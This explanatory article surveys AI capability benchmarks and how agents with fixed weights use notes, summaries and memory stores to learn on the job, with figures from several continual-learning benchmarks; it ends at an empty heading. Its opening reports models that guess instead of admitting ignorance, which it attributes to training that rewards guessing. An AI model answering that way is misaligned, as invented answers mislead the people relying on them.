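Artificial Analysis measures how often a model fails to admit that it doesn't know an answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

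This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second among all models in the number of facts it gets right. But if two models each know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000, one with Astra's rate will answer 236 of the other 400 wrongly, and one with Argon's rate will answer 16 wrongly. The 4.2% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra's false statements isn't comparable, because OpenAI tested for misleading claims that the model makes about its own capabilities.

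Artificial Analysis gives no human baseline, so the size of any shortfall relative to people is unknown. But a professional who made up answers to more than half the questions she couldn't answer would soon lose her clients' trust. Fixed weights are a poor explanation for this guessing, because Gemini 4 Argon's weights are also fixed and it seldom guesses. The more likely cause is how developers reward answers during training. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", a model scores higher on average by guessing. Experience on the job could still help a little, since an agent that found out which of its past answers were wrong could learn where to be careful.

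### Paid work

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which some tests sample directly. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as producing a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals compared a model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons. dig.watch's *OpenAI launches GPT‑5.2 for professional knowledge work* reports that the model worked more than eleven times as fast as the professionals, at a fraction of the cost.

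Counting ties as wins favors the model. A model that won 45 of 100 comparisons and tied 26 would score 71%, as would one that won 10 and tied 61. But GPT-5.2 is a year old and newer models are much stronger, so current models probably do outperform professionals on this kind of work. The tasks are well specified and come with the files they require, whereas in an office, finding out what the boss wants and which files to use can take longer than the work itself.

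The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in 2025, uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including 3D models, videos, architectural plans and games. Evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as acceptable. The score is the share of projects on which the answer is yes. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic now reports the following scores for this and two other tests of office work:

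| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | not given |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase, marked against a checklist | 66.1% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% | 61.8% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1669 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

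The best model in the table scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so it falls short of the freelancer's work on nearly three projects in five. This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that models outperform people at most paid work. But the model's score should be compared with what a second freelancer would score on the same briefs, rather than with 100%, since they would not always match the first freelancer either. If the two freelancers were equally good and evaluators always picked a winner, the second would score 50%. The index also leaves out jobs that freelancers botched, because it includes only work that clients had accepted.

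The other rows show that even the order of the models depends on the measure. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon do almost equally well on AA-Briefcase's checklist, but Opus 5.5's Elo rating is 189 points higher, which implies that it would win about three out of four direct comparisons. Their documents evidently include much the same content, and something else makes Opus 5.5's preferable.

The lack of continual learning explains little of the shortfall on these tests. A freelancer who takes on a new client also starts without any history. Fable 5.2 also scored more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as the previous version, though neither can change its weights while it works, so the gain came from Anthropic training a better model. The tests don't measure what would happen on a tenth project for the same client, when a freelancer would know, for example, that the client dislikes serif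 fonts and always wants the source files.

Task-length estimates give a rough idea of how much that kind of knowledge helps. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. It also found that this length had doubled about every seven months for leading models. That model is now long out of date, but a side experiment in the same study is still relevant. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. By that measure, a model that can do eight hours of a newcomer's work does what an experienced maintainer would finish in about 27 to 96 minutes.

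Some of the maintainers' advantage may come from being better programmers or choosing tasks that suited them, rather than from learning on the job. But the range is wide enough to matter for any claim about replacing experienced staff, because a model can beat skilled newcomers at a task and still be slower than a colleague who has looked after the system for three years.

### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of old test questions in a model's training data, because nobody knows the answers yet. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single question it is

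(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuously updated forecasting tournament. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081 after an adjustment for question difficulty, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Extrapolating from the models' progress, the institute expected them to catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If its central estimate was right, the models have caught up by now, so the 2025 scores cannot show that they still forecast worse than the best people.

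A model with fixed weights has a handicap at forecasting because its training doesn't include news after its cutoff date. Web search removes most of that handicap, but it doesn't supply the feedback that makes superforecasters good, which is a long record of their own predictions and whether they turned out right. A harness could let the model read its own record, and comparing its Brier scores with and without that record would directly measure how much it learns from the feedback.

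### Combining the results into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of reasoning. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. These figures are good evidence of rapid progress, but the index has no human score for comparison, so it cannot show when a model overtakes people.

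Such indices also depend on which tests they include. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index in September. The same model scores about 57 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis had adopted by November. A model's overall score can also rise while it gets worse at some tasks. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about code, because it left out key facts more often.

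*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, is unusual in building its overall score from human abilities and in giving the storage of new long-term memories its own place among them. The ten abilities, worth ten points each, come from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence. The paper scored two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
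| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score is more than double GPT-4's, but their scores for storing memories are the same. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that models had come halfway to storing memories as people do.

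The problem gets worse as the other scores rise. Take one system that scores 95% on nine abilities and 2% on the tenth, and another that scores 85.7% on all ten. Their averages are identical:

(9 × 95 + 2) / 10 = 85.7

The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is still 85.7 for the even system but falls to about 65 for the uneven one. A single score of zero would make it zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) rescored the same results with a range of averages, from the ordinary one to others that penalize weaknesses more heavily, and GPT-5's total fell from 57% to about 24%.

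The appropriate average depends on the work. A hospital that wants a second opinion on written cases can use the uneven system's strengths and ignore the tenth ability, which is one reason a system such as MAI-DxO can be very useful despite everything it lacks. An employer who wants someone to run a department needs all ten abilities in the same person, so the lowest score may determine whether a candidate is suitable.

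Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows as a workaround that can hide a missing ability to store memories, and they would prefer a memory that persists. That is reasonable for comparing a model's mind with a person's. But GPT-5's zero for storing memories was a result for one model in 2025, and an agent that keeps good notes could do better on the same tests without any change to its weights.

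## How memory and notes work when the weights are fixed

Suppose an agent answers questions about a shop's database. It reports an average order of $4,250, and the manager replies that this can't be right. The agent compares a few rows with invoices and finds that the orders table stores prices in cents, while the refunds table stores them in dollars. The correct average is $42.50. The model's weights don't change, so the agent can use this lesson again only if the harness puts some record of it in the model's context. The entries below are invented examples of what six common methods might save.

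| Method | What the model might see later |
|---|---|
| Full history | The wrong query, the manager's reply, the invoices and everything else from that session |
| Compaction | "Corrected the average order value to $42.50." |
| Notes file | "Orders are in cents, refunds in dollars. Checked against five invoices." |
| Automatic extraction | "The shop's order prices are in cents." |
| Maintained playbook | "Item 14 (helped 6 times, misled once): check units before combining tables. Orders are in cents." |
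| Saved reasoning | The agent's working, including its discarded theory that the prices were in another currency |

### Keeping the history, or a summary of it

The simplest method is to leave everything in the context window. The harness adds each message, query and result, and the model has all of it available for every reply. Nothing disappears until the session ends or the window fills up. But models use long texts less reliably than short ones. Anthropic says they gradually become less precise at finding information and reasoning across distant parts of the text as the context grows. An agent that learned about the cents in the morning and spent the afternoon on delivery schedules may overlook the lesson even though it is still in the window.

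Once the harness compacts the history, the model reads only the summary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls this step irreversible and often lossy. In the table, the summary keeps the corrected figure but drops the reason for it, so the agent could make the same mistake on the next question about sales. The model that writes the summary has to choose what to keep before it receives later questions.

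A harness can also delete material from an agent's context by rule. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as their contexts grow, calls this context editing. For example, the harness might remove old database results but keep the agent's conclusions, which is often worthwhile because the agent can run the query again. Anthropic offers developers compaction, tool result clearing and a memory tool as separate features. Its Claude Code combines compaction with two kinds of memory that last across sessions.

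### Notes that the model writes itself

A notes file remains after the session ends. The agent writes to it while working, and in a later session it can open the file, correct it or delete parts of it. Whatever the agent didn't write down is lost unless the harness also keeps the transcript. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

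Anthropic tested this on a task much like the shop's. Claude answered a series of questions from a database, received the right answer after each one, and could then write a note. Each question began a new session, with only the notes carried over. 凤凰网 reports large differences between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses, which in the shop would be notes like "prices may be in cents?" Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first model whose entries mostly contained a rule, the evidence for it and warnings about traps. In the shop, such an entry would state which table uses which unit and how Claude had checked this.

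Notes help a model only if it reads them. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score.

### Automatic extraction and search

Other systems take the decision away from the agent. Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a program that runs alongside a conversation and updates a database of short facts after each exchange:

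1. A language model reads the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the conversation. It lists the facts worth keeping.
2. For each fact, the program finds the ten stored memories closest to it in meaning. It does this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about.
3. The model then adds the fact, uses it to expand an existing memory, deletes a memory that it contradicts, or changes nothing.

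When a question arrives, the program retrieves the memories most similar to it and places them in the context window. This leaves out the conversation those memories came from and any fact that the first step did not extract, such as the refunds in the table.

The search can also miss the right memory. The question "How did the Leeds branch do last month?" has little in common with a stored sentence about cents, although the answer depends on it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test. The framework selected only six memories before seeing each puzzle. The right rule was available 154 times but was selected only 40 times, so it couldn't help the agent the other 114 times.

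Chhikara and colleagues report that Mem0 uses over 90% fewer tokens than rereading the whole conversation. But their test conversations averaged about 26,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window, so the main benefits there were lower cost and faster replies.

*The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026) proposes that the harness keep complete logs of past events instead of extracting what seems important. The agent searches the logs when it has a question, so nobody has to guess in advance what will matter. Kumar, who writes on the blog of the software vendor Hatchery, reports that this beats specialized memory systems on the major benchmarks. But the agent still has to suspect that there is something to look for, and an agent that has forgotten about the cents has no obvious reason to search for "cents".

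### A playbook that grows by small changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, treat notes as a playbook of numbered entries. Their method, ACE, uses the same language model in three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt. The Curator turns those lessons into a few short entries, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook, updates the counts of helpful and harmful uses, and removes near-duplicates. For the next task, the model has the playbook in its context window, but no details of earlier attempts except those the Reflector picked out.

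The small changes guard against what the researchers call context collapse. They observed it while testing an earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its notes at every step. The tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. At step 60 the notes ran to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. The same model had scored 63.7% with no notes, so the rewrite turned a 3-point gain into a 6.6-point loss. This is a single case and doesn't show how often collapse happens, but any system that lets a model replace all its notes at once runs the same risk.

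ACE doesn't protect against bad lessons. In labeling financial documents, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% when the Reflector received the correct answers as the work went on, but lowered it to 67.3% when the Reflector didn't. On AppWorld, ACE helped even without correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code had worked. The shop's agent similarly depended on the manager for feedback. If nobody had objected to $4,250, the agent might have recorded it as the shop's normal order value and checked later results against it.

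### Reasoning that users don't see

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users usually see only the answer or a summary of the steps. The harness can discard this reasoning after each reply or make it available to the next request. In the shop, the reasoning might show that the agent suspected a different currency, then compared five invoices and ruled that out. If the harness keeps only "$42.50", the agent may repeat the investigation an hour later. AAIF's *Agent memory* lists saved conversation state, which OpenAI offers, among the current forms of agent memory. The model doesn't have to write anything extra for its reasoning to be saved, but saved reasoning takes up space, it usually stays with one conversation, and users can't easily check it for mistakes.

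A system can also save the numbers that a model computes internally while reading a text. In the simplest case, this only spares the model from processing the same text twice. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a compact set of such numbers to stand in for a long document, using questions that a model writes about the document. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that people can hardly inspect experience stored this way or correct a single fact in it, and that it works only with the model that produced it. By contrast, a manager could correct a line such as "refunds are in cents" in a notes file in seconds.

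### What the products do

Anthropic mostly uses files for memory. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which describes memory in Anthropic's service for running agents, explains that Claude edits its memories with the same tools it uses for other files. Several agents can share a memory store. A company can make one store read-only for everyone and give each user a separate one that agents can edit. The shop could keep the units for every table in the read-only store, so that no agent could change them by mistake.

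Anthropic's *Dreams* warns that these memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. To fix this, Anthropic launched a process called dreaming as a research preview in May (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Between sessions, Claude reads a memory store together with up to 100 past transcripts and writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and looks for patterns that can't be seen in any single session, such as several agents each having trouble with the same units. The old store stays intact, so a person can compare the two before switching.

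Transcripts matter because they can be used to correct wrong notes. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was playing *Pokémon Red* with a note that placed a building on the wrong side of a mountain, so Claude kept falling down a ledge that led back to where it had come from. A dream compared the note with the transcript and corrected it. *Claude Managed Agents Dreams* reports that the run with the corrected note reached the next city at action 1,935, while neither the run with the wrong note nor a run without memory got past the mountain. This is only one example, and Kumar finds that for strong models dreaming adds nothing over searching the logs.

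Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file into each session, and uses them as an index to the rest of its memory. According to MemOS, a memory software vendor, the Claude app stored memory as a daily summary until July 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with separate entries that Claude can update during a conversation.

OpenAI began with saved memories in ChatGPT, which relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. These memories tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that compiles memories from past chats. The Decoder describes the latest version as a set of written profiles, sorted by subjects such as work and travel, in which users can correct individual entries. In OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to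 Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*. The latest version still missed about one fact in six, and the tests measured recall rather than improvement at a task. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the feature doesn't retain every detail.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate memory feature. OpenAI's *Memories* says it is off by default and advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in a written instruction file instead. *Codex CLI Memories* (2026) describes two stages. Once a session has been idle for six hours, a small model extracts lessons from it. When enough lessons have accumulated, another agent merges them into a memory file and a shorter summary, and later sessions start with the summary. With the default six-hour wait, a lesson about the cents learned at ten in the morning would not reach a session that began at two in the afternoon.

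Google offers developers a service called Memory Bank, which extracts facts from an agent's conversations and retrieves them later, much as Mem0 does. Digital Applied's *Agent Memory in 2026* (2026) dates Memory Bank's launch to Google's developer conference in May.

### How notes go wrong

A note can be correct when the agent writes it and false a month later. An agent might note that a shop's orders table stores amounts in cents. If the shop's engineers later convert the table to dollars, an agent that still divides by 100 will report a $43 average order as 43 cents. An agent with no notes would have looked at the table. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

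If the old note stays after a correction is added, the agent has one note that says cents and another that says dollars, and which one it follows may depend on which one the search returns. Mem0 and dreaming both try to remove the contradiction. Dreaming normally keeps the latest value, which is a sensible default, but the latest note is sometimes wrong. Notes can also lose information when several agents write at once. In another Anthropic experiment, agents summarizing acquisition contracts shared one table of terms and overwrote each other's entries, and a brief based on their notes covered only 41 of 57 required facts. After Claude revised the instructions so that each contract got its own page, written by one agent, the notes preserved all 57.

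Some agents record events without drawing any lesson from them. In *Pokémon Red*, the older Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it met. After about 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one of the game's badges, and it was spending more and more time on the files. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges at a similar point. It wrote down plans and rules it had tested, and left out things that the screen displays, such as how much money the player has. A reference work can also include too much detail. Claude once turned ten documents into a set of 68 linked pages that was 1.77 times as long as the originals.

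A note can look like a tested rule but have little evidence behind it. After failing seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded on the next attempt and recorded the new timing as the remedy for repeated failures. Catching Pokémon depends partly on luck, so that attempt might have worked with the old timing too. A person could easily form the same superstition, but an agent that reads the rule at the start of every session is less likely to abandon it.

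Agents also apply good notes in the wrong place. The shop's agent might divide refunds by 100 too, or assume that the next client's database uses cents. Models differ in how well they avoid this, and some tend to treat anything near the top of the context window as important. Dreaming can move a note into the text that the harness loads for every session. The agent then no longer has to search for the note, but any mistake in it can affect every session.

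These failures compound. If each of the four steps (storing a lesson, finding it, acting on it and judging whether it fits the case) succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 66% of lessons would help. In Lorica's example, the right rule reached the agent only 26% of the time, so writing the rules better could not have helped much.

### How much notes can hold

Compared with weights, notes have very little room. A model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens chooses each token from 2¹⁷ possibilities, so a token can carry at most 17 bits. Notes of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of an academic paper, can therefore carry at most

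10,000 × 17 = 170,000 bits

A small add-on of 10 million trainable weights, stored at 16 bits each, has room for

10,000,000 × 16 = 160,000,000 bits

or about 940 times as much. Real notes carry far fewer bits than the maximum, because most sequences of tokens are nonsense and the next word in a sensible one is partly predictable. But the figure for weights is also only a ceiling. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) makes the same calculation for one input vector, a list of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each. It could in theory hold about 1,931 tokens, yet a language model ordinarily uses such a vector to represent just one.

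The sum doesn't show which method teaches a model more, because a note can prompt the model to use knowledge already in its weights. The payment company Stripe records most amounts in the smallest unit of the currency, so $42.50 becomes 4,250, but 500 yen stays 500 because yen have no smaller unit. A model that learned this in training needs only the note "amounts follow Stripe's convention" to handle both currencies. The note holds perhaps 100 bits in a few tokens, but it lets the model apply knowledge that would fill a page of documentation.

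Many workplace lessons also contain little information. For example, recording which of 40 columns are in cents takes at most 40 bits. Extra capacity in the weights is useful only if the agent's experience contains enough information to fill it, and one corrected query contains very little.

Notes are not enough when the model has no relevant knowledge or skill to draw on. A description of an unfamiliar language might take hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model would have to consult it for every sentence. Patel's saxophone student has a different problem, since no amount of written instruction would train her fingers. Changing the weights may help with lessons like these in ways that notes can't.

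### Whether better notes would be enough

The argument for prosaic continual learning is that agents could learn on the job without a breakthrough in updating weights. After each task, the agent would write a few short notes that every later session would load, and detailed documentation that later sessions could look up when needed. People need long-term memory partly because they can hold so little in mind at once, so a model that can keep several books in its context window may need it less.

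Suppose the window holds a million tokens, a task needs half of them, and the agent finishes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. The notes fill the other half in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

If a model needs only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, 500,000 tokens will last 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a stronger model, which can take over the notes, compress them and continue.

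Developers could also train models to write better notes. A model would finish a task and write notes, and fresh copies would use them on the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note.

The argument has acknowledged uncertainties. Its figures are guesses, and its training method is a sketch. Writing a good note is hard because the model has to work out what it learned in the current session and how a copy without that experience will read the note. A factory robot might need much longer notes than a programmer, including maps and a record of every past mistake. Training might also produce notes too dense for people to read.

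Most of the failures above happen long before the agent runs out of space, which the 50-day estimate treats as the main limit. Claude Code loads at most 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, or roughly 6,000 tokens of English, too little for even one day of notes at the assumed rate. The agent would have to search for everything else, and in Lorica's example the search missed the right rule.

Notes also can't make the model itself more capable. An agent that relies on them learns more and more about the shop, but its general reasoning can't improve until the next release. This may matter less than it seems, because an employee's general reasoning doesn't improve much on the job either. In her first year, she mostly gains knowledge of the work and practice at it, and notes capture the knowledge much better than the practice.

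## Experiments that compare agents with and without their past experience

An agent that does well on the fortieth task in a series may have learned a lot from the first thirty-nine, or it may have been that good from the start. To find out which, researchers give the agent the same tasks twice, with the same model and tools, once in a stateful run that keeps its earlier experience and once in a stateless run that wipes it before each task. The agent's existing ability and the difficulty of the tasks affect both scores. The learning gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score, and it is negative if the experience made the agent do worse.

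### Why ordinary test questions won't do

People who write benchmarks try to make the questions varied and independent, so answering a question about kidney failure doesn't help an agent with the next one, about contract law. If an experiment simply strung these questions together, which is the easiest way to build one, even a perfect learner would score about the same with or without its past experience. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared task sequences in which later tasks could reuse partial answers, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with sequences that had no deliberately arranged overlap. The sequences without arranged overlap barely separated good memory designs from bad ones. On these sequences, memory often produced small gains and sometimes made the agents worse.

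The overlap also has to be something the model doesn't already know. A model that read a famous program's code during training would do well on it at once and have little to gain from practice. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for its tasks. First attempts must leave plenty of room for improvement, the problems within a task must share some hidden structure, and each attempt must produce evidence that helps with later ones. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task. The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains: fixing bugs, monitoring radio frequencies, estimating survival from studies of a fictional disease, answering questions about a database, playing poker against predictable opponents, and forecasting furniture sales.

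### The database task and the gain formula

The database task resembles the shop whose orders were in cents. It holds Amazon product data in ten tables with obscure names, and electronics prices are in cents while the other two product groups use dollars. The agent gets 40 questions, such as how many verified purchases there were in electronics, and may send up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each one. A correct answer after q queries earns

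1 − q/15

and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers which table and column to use may need a single query and earn 0.93, while one that has to find them again may need five and earn 0.67. After question 20 the database changes without warning. A new price column appears beside the old one, for example, so an agent that trusts its memory will use outdated prices.

Asawa and colleagues express the gain as a share of the improvement that was possible:

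normalized gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.053 points out of 40 with its experience and 8.200 without it. Those are means of 0.5513 and 0.2050 per question, and the maximum is 1, so

(0.5513 − 0.2050) / (1 − 0.2050) = 0.436

Experience closed 43.6% of the gap between the agent's starting score and a perfect score. Measuring gain as a share of that gap keeps a system that starts near the top from looking like a poor learner, but a high gain doesn't mean the system performs well. A system that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has a gain of 50%, while one that rises from 0.7 to 0.8 has a gain of 33%, even though the second ends with a higher score.

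### Plain history against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The largest average gain across the six domains, 25.4%, came from the simplest method, which leaves the whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most. The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026, though some of the figures had changed. None of the systems used a model newer than April's Claude Opus 4.7.

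| System | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

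The evidence only partly supports the paper's conclusion that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. ACE does badly in both versions. But Mem0, which extracts facts automatically, matched plain history on the same model in June and now beats it on the leaderboard, and the notepad's gain with GPT-5.4 has doubled. The paper's margins of error are also wide, at about six points either way for Mem0 and nine for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

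Those margins don't account for chance variation in the stateless scores. The researchers ran most systems five times with their experience but only once without it, reasoning that question order doesn't affect a stateless agent. But its score can still vary between runs. On the database task, GPT-5.4's stateless score ranged from 3.5 to 6.0 points out of 40 depending on the harness, and one run per harness isn't enough to tell how much of that range was chance. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) uses a better procedure, comparing every memory method with the same average of five stateless runs.

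The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Applying the formula to the paper's totals for Sonnet 4.6 gives these normalized gains:

| Task | Full history | Notepad | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 71% | 75% | 65% |
| Database questions | 25% | 11% | 44% |
| Radio monitoring | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| Bug fixing | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| Disease studies | 7% | 16% | −13% |
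| Poker | 3% | −25% | 7% |

The notepad was the best of the three at sales forecasting and disease studies, but it lost badly at poker. Poker accounts for nearly two thirds of its average shortfall against full history. Without poker, the averages would be about 27% for the notepad and 30% for full history. The poker opponents change every few dozen hands, from one who calls every bet to one who folds too easily, so notes about one opponent are bad advice against the next. This may explain the poor poker result, though the scores alone can't confirm it. The gains at bug fixing may have been small because the models already knew the two public Python projects the bugs come from.

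Two of the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe show that agents can ignore past experience or be misled by it. In the disease task, one agent had notes from earlier studies that were relevant to 28 groups of patients missing from the current data. It decided that those groups belonged to some other study and submitted the same three survival figures for all of them. In the sales task, an agent with a score of 0.945 out of 1 concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its next score was 0.936. Although a drop of 0.009 in a score that covers 75 forecasts is weak evidence about one product, the agent then concluded that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16% a year, from 321 to 580.

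### Keeping old knowledge and absorbing new

Two agents with equal gains can learn in different ways. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the conditions change, when the agent has only older experience to use. Plasticity is the gain on the problems after that, once the agent has had some feedback under the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad showed the most stability. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no stability, so they gained from practice under given conditions but kept little of that gain when the conditions changed.

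The split is useful for comparing systems, but it can't show which kind of learning matters more, because each part is weighted by its number of problems. In the database task, only two of the 40 questions open a new set of conditions, and the agent has no experience yet at the first one. Stability can therefore add only a few points there, however well the agent remembers. Stability also measures whether old knowledge helps with a new problem, which isn't quite the same as whether the agent can still solve the old ones. The poker task comes closer to testing retention, because two of the opponents return later.

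### What changes with a different harness or a mixed workload

In *Grounding Agent Memory*, a Microsoft team (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the database task with GPT-5.4. The model scored 8.60 points out of 40 without memory, 21.39 with the full history and 20.00 with a searchable store of lessons. The normalized gain from the full history was about 41%, compared with 24% for the same model and method in the original experiment. The Microsoft team ran the model at a very high reasoning setting inside GitHub Copilot's software, while the original experiment used default settings, so a single figure for how well GPT-5.4 learns would be misleading.

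The team then let the agent that writes the lessons query the database before saving them. This raised the score to 22.60, the highest of the four, although the margins of error overlap. The notes changed more clearly than the score. Without checking, the agent wrote in one note that an average gave the wrong answer and that some other price field must be needed. With checking, it wrote down which tables to join, which rows to keep and which column to average. The full-history setup used the fewest queries but took 5.42 million input tokens, compared with 1.69 million for the checked notes.

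That difference grows with time. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) also uses a reset agent for comparison, but it scores the late part of a long run instead of averaging over a few dozen problems. An agent that gains nothing on its first ten questions and 60 points on every later one averages a gain of 45 points over 40 questions and 57 over 200, so a short test understates how well it learns. The paper also notes that a transcript that stores useful facts gets longer and more expensive with every question, so the cheapest method on a short run may not stay cheap.

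Plain history has a further advantage in *Continual Learning Bench*, where everything in it concerns a single task. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) compares one history of everything with separate histories, in which the harness sends each problem to the experience it judges relevant. Gains here are differences in normalized reward from the same model's stateless run:

| Model | One history | Separate histories | Separate histories with a further learning step |
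|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.043 | 0.307 | 0.381 |
| Opus 5 | −0.029 | 0.193 | 0.265 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.019 | 0.229 | 0.265 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.028 | 0.159 | 0.207 |

Some of these models are newer than any on the leaderboard. They learn a good deal when given the relevant experience, but almost nothing when all their experience is mixed together. An office assistant who deals with invoices, travel and hiring on the same day accumulates mixed experience, so the success of plain history on single tasks probably doesn't carry over to such a job.

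Larger comparisons also find that memory usually helps, but that elaborate memory systems can lower scores. *SCLATE* (2026) ran ten models through 346 rounds of work, and every memory setup beat the same harness without memory. But adding a specialized memory system to a harness that already kept its own notes lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, also found that working through tasks in sequence generally helps, though the gain varies widely by model and domain.

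### Research tasks with a deadline

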